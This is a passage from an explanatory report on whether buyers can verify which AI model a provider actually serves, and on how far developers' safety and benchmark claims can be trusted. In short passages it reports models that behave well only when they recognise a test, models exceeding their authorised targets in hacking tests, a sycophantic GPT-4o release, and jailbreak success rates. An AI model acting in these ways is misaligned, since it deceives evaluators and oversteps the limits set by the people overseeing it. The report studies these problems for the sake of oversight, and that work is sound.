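An alias can lead users to a different model from the one that was tested, even when everybody follows the documentation. DeepSeek has offered a model under the name `deepseek-chat` since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall traced ten documented releases behind that name over nineteen months, or about one every two months. A hospital that used `deepseek-chat` throughout would have received each new release without changing its code, and any safety tests it ran at the start would soon have applied to an older model.

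DeepSeek listed these releases in its public notes. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" only for changes in behaviour that a company makes without disclosing which version changed and when. They want rules on when a change requires disclosure or new tests. A public changelog helps only those customers who read it and then test the new version.

Other companies also reassign existing model names to newer models. According to Google's cloud documentation, its auto-updated alias always points to the latest stable Gemini model. Groq, which hosts models, automatically redirects requests for some older Llama models to newer ones. Customers get improvements, possibly including safety fixes, without any work. If the hospital insists on a fixed snapshot, its safety tests stay relevant for longer, but it may keep using a model vulnerable to a jailbreak that the developer has fixed in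 the next version.

A newer version can also be worse. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic, and changed the system prompt of the version that stayed in service. Users would have seen the same name, GPT-4o, throughout. For a hospital, a model that agrees with whatever patients already believe about their symptoms is a safety problem.

### The same model from different hosts

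Hospitals often buy software through a cloud host they already use, so the officer may get Larch Mini from that host instead of its developer. Abraham and Bucknall found several ways a host's version can differ from the developer's.

Hosts may keep a model in service after its developer has retired it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's listing ran until September 10. Cohere retired one version of its Command R model eleven months before Amazon's end date for it. A hospital that buys from Amazon might therefore be using a model that the developer no longer serves directly.

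Filters can differ too. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, and OpenAI's own API doesn't have this filter. The filter may well help the hospital, but it might also block harmless questions about drugs or sexual health.

Hosts also run the same weights at different levels of precision. Together AI serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq doesn't disclose the precision it uses. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI publishes the precision it uses for each model.

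Customers can sometimes find this information elsewhere. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists models reached through OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers to many hosts. One host offered DeepSeek V3.2 at 4-bit precision, and three others offered it at 8-bit. Meta's Llama-3-8B was available at 16-bit from one host and at 4-bit from another. Since lower precision makes some models refuse less often, the officer should ask which precision the host uses and run her tests at that setting.

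The host Replicate already has a much better way to identify what it runs. It labels each deployment with a content hash, a short string of characters computed from the files. Changing even one bit of the files changes the hash. Older versions remain available under their own hashes, so a laboratory can publish the hash with its test results and a customer can request that exact version a year later.

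Abraham and Bucknall take Replicate's hashes as evidence that developers could permanently tie a result to one version if they wanted to. That seems right for a model's weights. Tying a result to a whole deployed system is harder, because a hash that covered the filters, prompts and serving software would change every time an engineer adjusted one of them. The developer would also have to decide which parts to include. Even with a hash, a customer relies on Replicate to run the version she requested.

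### How outsiders can detect a change

If the supplier provides no hash, an outsider can compare the model's current answers with its earlier ones. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so one different answer doesn't show that the model has changed. The tester has to ask the question many times in each period and compare how often each answer appears.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an often-cited early study of drift, compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that those versions were explicitly different. The comparison is evidence that a newer version can behave differently, which is a reason to be careful with aliases, but not that a developer changed a fixed snapshot.

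*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from companies that host Meta's Llama models with answers from the original weights, which was possible because Meta publishes them. It tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, where an endpoint is one model as served by one company. In summer 2024, 11 of the 31 gave a different distribution of answers from Meta's weights. Quantization or further training could explain such a difference, but so could a watermark, which a host might add to make the text traceable.

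Chauvin and colleagues have since developed a much cheaper method called B3IT, which needs only the first word or so of each answer. A language model scores every possible next token, and at a temperature of zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness, it should always choose the highest-scoring one. B3IT relies on the few prompts for which the top two tokens are almost exactly tied. For these prompts, tiny variations in the computation, such as rounding errors, make the answer vary from one request to the next. Even a very small change to the weights tends to break the tie, after which the model chooses the same token every time.

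The test works as follows.

1. The tester sends many very short prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keeps five whose answers varied.
2. She sends each of the five prompts another 50 times and records how often each token appears. This is the baseline.
3. Later, perhaps once a day, she sends each of the five prompts three more times.
4. For each prompt, she calculates the distance between the new shares and the baseline, and then averages the five distances.

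The distance is half the sum of the differences between the old and new shares. If two tokens each appeared half the time in the baseline and one now appears every time, it is

½ × (|1 − 0.5| + |0 − 0.5|) = 0.5.

An unchanged model can produce the same result by chance. If two answers are equally likely, three samples will all match 2 × (½)³ = 25% of the time, so an alarm based on one prompt would be weak evidence of a change. The chance that this happens for all five prompts on the same day is 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand. When three answers split two to one, the distance is only about 0.17, which pulls the average below 0.5. In their study of commercial services, Chauvin and colleagues also required the distance to stay below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four days.

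They tested the method, B3IT, on nine small open models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters) that they had altered by known amounts. B3IT scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means, roughly, that a randomly chosen altered model got a larger distance than an unaltered one 90% of the time. For models with just one step of extra training, the score was 0.87. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, and the next best text-only method scored 0.61 at that cost.

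The officer can't tell from those scores how many false alarms to expect, because that depends on where she sets the threshold. Chauvin and colleagues give formulas for upper bounds on the error rates of a simpler version, which raises an alarm whenever a token appears in only one of the two samples. With perfect two-way ties and three new answers per prompt, that version would flag an unchanged model on at least one of the five prompts about 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). With ten new answers per prompt, the rate would fall to about 1%.

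The researchers then monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public changelog confirms one of these changes, which occurred on January 29, 2026, when Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to one with 14 billion. Two of the other changes may have been similar replacements of a DeepSeek model, but the hosts haven't confirmed this.

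Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints and found at least one prompt suitable for B3IT on only 73% to 78% of them, depending on how hard they looked. They had excluded endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average. The most expensive model on OpenAI's list costs twenty times that for input alone, so the study provides little evidence about flagship models. The method also can't identify the cause of a change, which might be new hardware harmlessly breaking a tie. It might also miss a change such as a weaker filter for questions about drug doses, if that change doesn't affect the test prompts.

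The main limitation for the hospital is that B3IT compares an endpoint only with its own past. If the supplier replaced Larch Mini the day before the first measurement, the test would treat the replacement as the original and report no change. The officer could partly address this by recording the baseline on the same day as the hospital's own safety tests. An alarm would then be a reason to repeat those tests, but she still wouldn't know whether the hospital ever had the model described in the developer's card.

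### Checking for a substitute

A host could also answer most requests with the right model and send the rest to a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The tester runs the advertised model on her own computer and calculates how surprising each of the host's answers would be if that model had written it. She then adjusts for differences that affect all the answers, since an honest host may use a different temperature or add its own system prompt. If too many answers are still very surprising, she flags the host.

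The researchers tried the test on 26 apparently honest endpoints. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. Most were probably much lower, since no endpoint exceeded 3.5% in three of the four test conditions. The researchers also simulated dishonest hosts that sent 10% of requests to another model. With 200 requests, the test caught at least 69% of these hosts in 13 of 16 cases.

In one exception, however, the host replaced some answers from Qwen3.8-27B with answers from the older Qwen3.6-27B. When the older model's answers came from an outside company using its usual settings, the test detected the substitution 69% of the time. When they came from the developer's own platform, the test never detected it, and raising the share of replaced answers to a quarter increased detection to only 7%. The chance of detecting the same substitute can therefore depend heavily on how it is served.

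Quantization can also be hard to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried Gao and colleagues' method on quantized versions of small models, and the method detected them less than 20% of the time. The paper also found large differences between copies of the same model, apparently because of the software that ran them. Such a test can therefore miss a host that uses lower precision or flag one that serves the right model.

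Tests that require the advertised model's weights don't work for closed models such as GPT-5. For these models, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that compares a reseller with the developer's official API. The tester repeatedly asks both to make simple choices, such as picking a number or a colour, because different models tend to favour different answers. An audit takes 250 requests to the reseller, and the estimated cost was less than five cents for each of the four models priced. The audit had high detection rates when one of 16 models completely replaced another, but for some models a small change in settings also triggered an alarm.

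Miao and colleagues have to assume that the official API serves the right model. Their test could show that a reseller's Larch Mini differs from the developer's, but not whether the developer's Larch Mini is the one described in the card. To check that, someone would have had to record the tested model's answers during the original evaluation, with the same settings.

### Unverifiable is not the same as broken

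All nine developers could have served exactly the models they tested and still scored zero on whether outsiders can verify that. Abraham and Bucknall measured what companies disclose, and they state that a low score isn't evidence of misconduct or an intent to deceive.

The best evidence on how often models change comes from an earlier study by Chauvin and colleagues. Some APIs return the probabilities of the leading candidate tokens along with the chosen token, and these probabilities reveal much more about the model. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour, over a total of more than four months, and looked for sudden shifts in the probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes.

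| Where the endpoints were | Endpoints | Combined years of tracking | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI and Azure | 18 | 4.4 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Seven other companies, mostly hosts of open models | 152 | 31.5 | 34 | 1.1 |

At the study's average rate, OpenAI's endpoints would have changed about six times, so finding no changes is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's models were more stable than most. The reasoning used for clean safety trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year (3 / 6.9). This assumes that changes to different endpoints are independent, which is doubtful when one company runs them all.

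The study also raised an alarm only at 12 or more standard deviations above the recent average, so it probably missed smaller changes. It covered only endpoints that return probabilities, which were 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, so the result for OpenAI may not apply to its other models.

It isn't known how many of the 37 changes affected safety, and some may have been harmless software updates rather than changes to a model. The researchers asked several companies about some of the earlier changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

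The figures are still a better starting point for the officer than treating every supplier alike. At the rates in the table, a typical endpoint at one of the seven other companies has about a 76% chance of going three months without a detected change. For OpenAI, the chance is about 90% even at the upper bound of 0.43. The officer therefore has more reason to repeat her tests regularly if the hospital buys an open model from a host.

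Even an honest developer doesn't always know what it is serving. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the bugs went undetected for weeks and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. While they went unnoticed, Anthropic could have sincerely assured the hospital that nothing had changed. The same year, altered system prompts reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X three times. The company blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a faulty update for the other.

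Tests that send a single letter also miss many changes outside the model's weights. Abraham and Bucknall couldn't inspect the routers or production system prompts at any of the nine developers. If the hospital relies on a filter to catch dangerous dosing advice, the officer can't learn from any of these studies how often the supplier changes the filter.

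## Developers' own results and independent benchmarks

Even if the hospital's Larch Mini has the same weights and filters as the one the developer tested, the purchasing officer still depends on the developer for the results, because the developer chose the tests, ran them and wrote the card. The fourth claim in her inference is that the card is accurate and complete.

She could check the card by looking up Larch Mini in an independent benchmark, but this helps only if the people who run the benchmark tested the model themselves. Some rankings that look independent use scores taken from developers' documents, and a match with those scores would not confirm the card's results.

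### What developers can test and outsiders usually can't

The officer shouldn't dismiss a developer's results just because the developer has a commercial interest in them. Developers can run tests that almost nobody else can. They have the model before release, when they can still fix a fault or hold the model back. Outside testers get access that early only by invitation, and sometimes only briefly, as Apollo Research did with GPT-6 Astra.

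Developers can also test a version of a model with its refusals removed, or give outsiders access to one, as OpenAI did for SecureBio's biology tests. They can study the model's internals too. In its comparison of eight developers, the Future of Life Institute describes Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the first public attempt to examine whether a frontier model's internal workings support its good behaviour or whether the model only simulates it. Anthropic also checked its training logs and its internal use of the model for signs of misalignment.

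Evidence from training logs is especially valuable because models often recognise tests. A developer with these logs is more likely than an outsider to notice that a model behaves well only when it classifies a conversation as a test.

Outsiders can inspect the internals of models with public weights, but this makes it harder to compare them with closed models. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that researchers may find more failures in models with public weights simply because they can test them more thoroughly. Developers of closed models may publish internal tests that nobody else could have run.

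### How accurate results can mislead

A developer's choice of tests can give readers the wrong impression even when every published number is accurate. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems, and the Future of Life Institute lists both Anthropic and OpenAI as using it to judge whether a model could speed up AI research. Anthropic used a hard subset, and OpenAI used 477 of the problems. A model that solved 75% of those 477 could score from 71.6% to 76.2% on all 500, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. Both companies may have had good reasons for their choices, but a reader comparing two "SWE-bench Verified" scores needs to know which problems each developer used.

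A developer can also run a test several times and publish the best result. Suppose Larch Mini fails on 3% of dangerous requests, and the developer tries it on ten different sets of 300. It will fail on an average of nine requests per set, but typically on only about five in the best of the ten. The developer can then report a failure rate of about 1.6%, roughly half the true one. Readers could correct for this if the developer mentioned the other nine sets.

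Unfair comparisons are probably more common than invented scores. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on models with public weights. In 22 reports, the developers copied some or all of the scores for competing models. They reran the competing models under one set of conditions in only eight, and only eight reports included a third-party evaluation. Two language models read the reports, and a third resolved differences between their answers, so a few of these counts may be off by one or two. But the first two agreed well on these questions, and a script checked that every passage they quoted was in the report.

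Copying competitors' scores is harmless if every developer ran the test the same way. Otherwise, a developer may be comparing its own model under the best settings with a competitor's under ordinary ones.

A safety comparison in OpenAI's announcement of Astra is hard to interpret for a similar reason. After an incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra never did. OpenAI's sentence reporting these results mentions that condition only for Sol. If Astra ran with the safeguards, some of the improvement may come from them rather than the model.

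OpenAI's 0% result applies only to its own test, since Astra attacked outside targets in some of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking challenges.

Independent research has its own biases. Ulurmak and Kurban note that successful new attacks make attractive papers, while failed attacks often go unpublished. Developers have the opposite incentive, to emphasise the defences they tested and leave out attacks they never tried. A reader may therefore overestimate how easy models are to break by reading only academic papers, or underestimate it by reading only system cards.

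### Corrections and outside tests in developers' documents

Some developers correct their own documents. According to Abraham and Bucknall, xAI used its model card for Grok 4.1 to correct an error in its earlier reporting. OpenAI has added material to published cards, and Anthropic removed a footnote that no longer applied.

A correction is modest evidence in the developer's favour, since the developer rechecked its results and admitted a mistake that outsiders might never have found. But anyone who relied on the earlier version was misinformed. The absence of corrections is harder to interpret, because the developer may have made no mistakes or nobody may have looked for them.

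Developers can make their documents more credible by including tests that outsiders ran, but these tests usually take up little space. In an earlier edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute counted the pages they took up.

| Card | Total pages | Pages on external evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus and Sonnet | 122 | 2 |
| o3 and o4-mini | 31.5 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 0.5 |

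Page counts are a crude measure because one page from a good outside laboratory can be more informative than 20 pages of easy tests. "External" can also describe quite different arrangements. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used 23 private hacking challenges developed with the security company Irregular. When an outside group helps write a test, it is harder for the developer to choose only easy questions, but Anthropic may still have run the test and scored the answers itself.

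Apollo Research ran its own tests of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reported the findings in its card. Readers therefore rely on OpenAI to summarise Apollo's work fairly, although Apollo could object publicly if the summary were unfair. METR, by contrast, published its own report on o3, so readers can compare it with OpenAI's account.

When outsiders test a model for a system card, the developer decides which version they get, for how long, and with which safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute got a misconfigured version of GPT-5.5's final cyber safeguards. An outside test in a system card is better evidence than the developer's word alone, but weaker than a test that outsiders could run whenever they liked.

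### When someone else repeats the test

Epoch AI, a research institute that runs and collects AI benchmarks, checked whether developers overstate their models' scores. It took the leading model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with its own measurement. The two scores didn't differ significantly for any of the eight models. For example, GPT-5's published score was 85.7% and Epoch measured 84.5%, while Grok 4's was 87.5% and Epoch measured 87.0%. Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

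The comparison could have missed small exaggerations. Given Epoch's margins of error, an overstatement had to reach roughly four to six points to count as significant. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from a third party that Mistral endorsed. Six of the other seven developers reported slightly higher scores than Epoch measured, and the average difference across the seven was 1.1 points. If the errors are independent, an average difference at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

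Anyone can check a GPQA score, and many people run the benchmark, so a developer that inflated its score would probably be caught. Most safety results in a system card come from private prompts and the developer's own graders, so nobody outside can repeat those tests exactly. Honest reporting on GPQA therefore gives only limited reason to trust the same companies' safety results.

Larger gaps do occur. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs, with a margin of three points. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in settings, but it often can't find the exact cause because the people who run benchmarks don't always publish their prompts and temperature.

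When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised second place on LMArena, a site where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one it released. LMArena then tested the released version, which came 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it changed its own rules. However, Meta's published GPQA score for Llama 4 Maverick was within the margin of error of Epoch's result, so a developer's score can be misleading on one benchmark and sound on another.

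The other case involved OpenAI's o3. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch measured about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing time, better supporting software or a different selection of problems. The released o3 was also a different model from the one announced in December. Both scores could therefore be accurate, but a customer who relied on the December figure would have expected too much of the released model.

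The same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the games, reports two best scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes each game to the model and returns its moves.

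With the standard harness, which is the same for every developer, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness used features OpenAI had designed for its models to preserve hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. Across six levels of reasoning effort, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness and between 96.7% and 99.9% with OpenAI's features. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

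OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with this harness and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the record instead. OpenAI recommends these settings for comparing models because they match how its own products work.

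Independent testers sometimes understate what a model can do. Epoch gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, so Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would get 25%. If a test of dangerous knowledge used the same rule, a model could look harmless because it formatted its answers badly.

But OpenAI's preferred settings suit only some purposes. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, one from the standard harness to compare developers under equal conditions and one to show what a model can do with its own developer's tools. To judge whether a model lacks a dangerous ability, the officer should use the higher score. To predict how Larch Mini will perform at the hospital, she needs a test with the hospital's own settings, which may differ from both of these setups.

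Readers also have to keep the two kinds of score apart. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The Next Web admits it made the same mistake. With the standard harness, Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol, still a huge improvement, but the mixed comparison made it look like thirteen times.

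Safety scores depend on the setup too. In figures that Ulurmak and Kurban collected, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted attacks 95% of the time when the attacker had one attempt and 37% of the time when the attacker had 100. A card that reported only the first figure would be accurate, but a hospital relying on it would badly underestimate its risk from persistent attackers. The hospital couldn't calculate the second figure from the first. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the model would resist all 100 attempts only 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰), not 37%. The real attempts probably weren't independent, or the two figures came from different kinds of attack.

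### Four ways to use a developer's material

An independent benchmark that uses developers' material can still be useful if readers know how the benchmark uses it. Suppose the developer of Larch Mini reports a refusal rate of 98%.

| Use | What the benchmark organisation does | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| As a score | Copies the 98% into its ranking | What the developer reported |
| To fill a gap | Tests most models itself, but uses the 98% for Larch Mini because it has no result of its own | Independent results for other models, but not for Larch Mini |
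| As a record of the declared method | Reads the card to find the prompts and settings, then runs the test again | An independent result that is comparable with the developer's |
| As the thing being graded | Gives the card marks for how fully it describes the test | How good the documentation is |

The officer should give the repeated test much more weight than the copied score, because only the repeated test is new evidence about how Larch Mini behaves. The copied score may still be correct, and she can use it if nothing better exists, but she shouldn't count the card and the ranking as two sources that agree.

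An organisation can reasonably fill gaps with developers' own scores if it labels them. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, and Epoch sorts these benchmarks by whether the scores come from its own tests, outside leaderboards, or developers' reports. The last group has 14 benchmarks, mostly older ones such as MMLU, but also Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that bears on safety. The outside leaderboards aren't all independent of developers either, since OpenAI created one of the listed benchmarks, GDPval.

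Ulurmak and Kurban's rule that a card is authoritative only on the developer's declared method seems right. A developer knows best how it ran a test, although it may describe the test badly. It has less authority on whether its model is safer than a competitor's, because it may have tested the competitor differently or not at all.

### An audit of ten models

Ulurmak and Kurban applied this approach to ten models, four closed and six with public weights. They used public evidence from model cards, safety reports and independent benchmarks, without running new tests, and converted it into seven basic scores for each model, where higher is better. They flagged 13 of the 70 basic scores as estimated.

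A second table in the same paper records whether a public source gave each value directly. The counts below come from the two tables.

| Score | Flagged as estimated, out of 10 | No directly reported value, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 0 (5 partly estimated) |
| Resistance to one attack attempt | 3 | 3 |
| Resistance to 100 attack attempts | 1 | 8 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | 1 | 1 |
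| Privacy | 3 | 4 |
| Transparency | 0 | 4 |
| Openness to audit | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 13 | 27 |

Ulurmak and Kurban treat the two as separate measures because one score can combine reported and estimated parts. That fits the capability scores, where the same five scores have flags and mix both kinds of evidence. It is less clear why seven of the eight indirect values for 100 attempts have no flag. A reader who saw only the flags would think that nine of the ten scores for 100 attempts were well supported, but a public source directly supported only two (Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2).

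Which model looks safest depends on whether indirect scores are counted. Llama 4 has the best score for resisting 100 attempts (0.52), followed by Mistral Large 3 (0.48) and GPT-5.3 (0.40), but all three scores are indirect. The best directly reported score is Claude Opus 4.5's 0.37. Llama 4 may be harder to break, but this evidence isn't enough to justify choosing it. Ulurmak and Kurban say that the table isn't a ranking.

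The overall safety score has a different problem, because it includes transparency and openness to audit. A hospital may care about both, but good documentation doesn't stop a model from giving dangerous advice. On average, the closed models scored about 0.16 higher than the models with public weights. In averages recalculated from the published scores, transparency and openness to audit account for about 54% of that difference.

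The researchers also didn't tie all seven scores for a model to one fixed version. Some of the listed names, such as "Llama 4" and "Gemini 3", are names of model families. One row may therefore combine an attack test on one version with a privacy test on another, and the combined results may not match any available model. Ulurmak and Kurban acknowledge this and call for future audits to test fixed versions under a common method.

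Independent evidence can thus be as vague about versions as a developer's card. The Future of Life Institute's later index also lists "GPT-5" and "Llama 4". Epoch links to full test records for `gpt-4-0613`, a dated snapshot, but its comparison of published scores lists "GPT-5" without a date. If the officer finds an independent result for "Larch", she still has to find out which version of Larch was tested.

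### What benchmark organisations accept from developers

Epoch runs some benchmarks itself and collects results for others. For the benchmarks it runs, it reports results only for models it can run itself, usually tests each one several times, and publishes the settings. Readers can also see the models' individual answers for most of these benchmarks. For the results it collects, Epoch cites the source of each number and prefers official leaderboards, but relies on their owners to verify the scores.

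Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models mainly by capability, and MLCommons, an industry consortium, also base their main results on tests they run themselves. MLCommons is more relevant to the hospital because its AILuminate benchmark grades how models respond to hazardous requests. MLCommons keeps the benchmark's official prompts secret so that developers can't train their models on them.

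ARC Prize also tries to prevent leaks. It keeps a partly private set of games, and its testing rules require every developer it tests to agree not to retain the data. It admits that some tasks may still leak over time because it has to send them to the developers' servers. It also warns that self-reported and third-party scores often use different data and prompts, and it bases its official results on a hidden test set.

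The Future of Life Institute's index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index both grade developers' documents. An important question for the Future of Life Institute is whether developers ran their final safety tests on the version they released, and it credits Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI with doing so. OpenAI's GPT-5 card gives no snapshot identifier, but OpenAI may have tested the released version without naming it there.

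The transparency index is the stricter of the two about evidence. For each question, it quotes the developer's disclosure, gives a score of 0 or 1, and explains the score. The index's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford CRFM, scores the R1 model 0 on how DeepSeek acquired the training data. DeepSeek had described the data for V3, but not all the data it added to turn V3 into R1. The graders therefore didn't accept a related model's documentation as a substitute for R1's.

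Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek a point for its data processing methods based on a general statement about its filters, with no separate account for R1. DeepSeek got four of the first 15 points.

The index gives points for disclosure rather than good practice. One question concerns the pay and protection of the people who produce training data, and a developer can earn the point by disclosing that it doesn't know their conditions. That makes sense in an index of transparency, but it means the officer can't use a high score as evidence that a model is safe.

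| Organisation | Main use of developers' material |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Runs some tests itself; fills gaps with outside and developer-reported scores, and gives the source |
| Artificial Analysis | Runs its main tests itself |
| MLCommons AILuminate | Runs its own tests with secret prompts |
| Future of Life Institute | Grades developers on what they disclose and do |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Grades disclosure, question by question |

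An AILuminate grade for Larch Mini would be the most useful of the five for the hospital, although the benchmark's prompts may have little to do with patients' questions. A good grade from either index would mainly suggest that there is enough documentation for the officer to ask the developer sensible questions.

### Whether outsiders may publish their tests

The developer's terms of service may also be a problem for an outside laboratory. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers restrict benchmarking, or restrict competing uses in ways that might cover it. Cohere prohibits using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against using their services for competing products. Abraham and Bucknall scored Meta, DeepSeek and AI21 as having no such restriction.

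Cohere's ban is much clearer than the other five. A university that publishes safety results or a hospital that tests a model before buying it isn't obviously building a competing product. But uncertainty about how a developer would interpret the clause may deter a small laboratory without a lawyer. Companies that host other people's models can impose restrictions too. Together AI, for example, prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

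Abraham and Bucknall argue that the danger is real. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a competing-product clause, and press reports they cite listed benchmarking among the concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the episode is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university or a hospital.

The study doesn't measure how many tests these clauses have prevented. The clauses haven't stopped all independent benchmarking, since Epoch and ARC Prize publish results for several of the same developers. OpenAI quoted an ARC Prize representative's praise in its announcement of Astra. If the clauses do discourage testing or publication, they are more likely to affect less famous testers or results that a developer wouldn't want to quote.

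Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. Testers might have to publish their methods, notify the developer and have no commercial purpose. A university that tested Larch Mini on patients' questions would probably qualify. The condition on commercial purpose might exclude a company that sells its benchmark results, however carefully it tests models.

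## What the law requires for new and changed models

The purchasing officer has so far relied on whatever developers chose to publish. The European Union and California now require developers of the largest models to report on safety, and these duties can apply when a developer changes an existing model as well as when it releases a new one. To find out whether anyone is legally required to publish a document about Larch Mini, she has to know how each law defines a single model, which changes require a new document, what the developer must publish and who checks it.

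### What counts as one model in the EU

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

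A developer's duties depend mainly on how much computation it used to train the model. The Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. The developer of a general-purpose model must document it, including its test results, and keep the documentation up to date. Regulators can request this documentation, and the developer must give businesses that build on the model the information they need to do so. The public gets only a summary of the training content.

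The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The developer must then also test the model for such risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

The Commission would count `larch-2026-03-10` and `larch-2026-06-02` as one model, though a hospital that used the first in April and the second in July would probably say it had used two. In the Commission's view, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, and everything the developer later does with the result, before or after release, belongs to the same model. The Commission chose this broad definition because techniques such as distillation and quantization make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law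 firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, the draft would have let a developer's own changes create a new model.

The broad meaning stops a developer from escaping its duties by renaming a model, but it may also delay those duties for older models that are retrained. Developers have until August 2, 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act. The Commission applies that deadline to a model's whole life, so a developer that retrains one of these models in 2026 can apparently still use it.

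### When a customer changes the model

Different rules apply if the hospital fine-tunes Larch Mini itself. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification as an indicator of such a change if it uses more than a third of the original model's training computation.

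Training computation is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the amount of training text. If the developer trained Larch Mini on 15 trillion tokens, the hospital would have to train it on about 5 trillion to reach the threshold. That is about 50,000 times as much text as the 100 million tokens in its letters to patients.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. But fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so the hospital could make Larch Mini noticeably less safe without anyone having to write a new document. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, criticises the "lack of specificity" about what makes a change significant and advises companies to consider carefully whether their work on a model has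 produced a new one.

### The Model Report

Developers can show that they meet the Act's duties by signing and following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its chapter on safety and security covers models with systemic risk. A developer that doesn't sign has to comply in some other way and show this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

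A developer that signs must normally send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. In the report, it has to justify accepting the model's systemic risks and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It also has to describe the versions on the market, including differences in their risks and safeguards, and compare test scores across versions. The AI Office gets the system prompt and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. One report may cover several models if the risk assessment for one makes no sense without the others.

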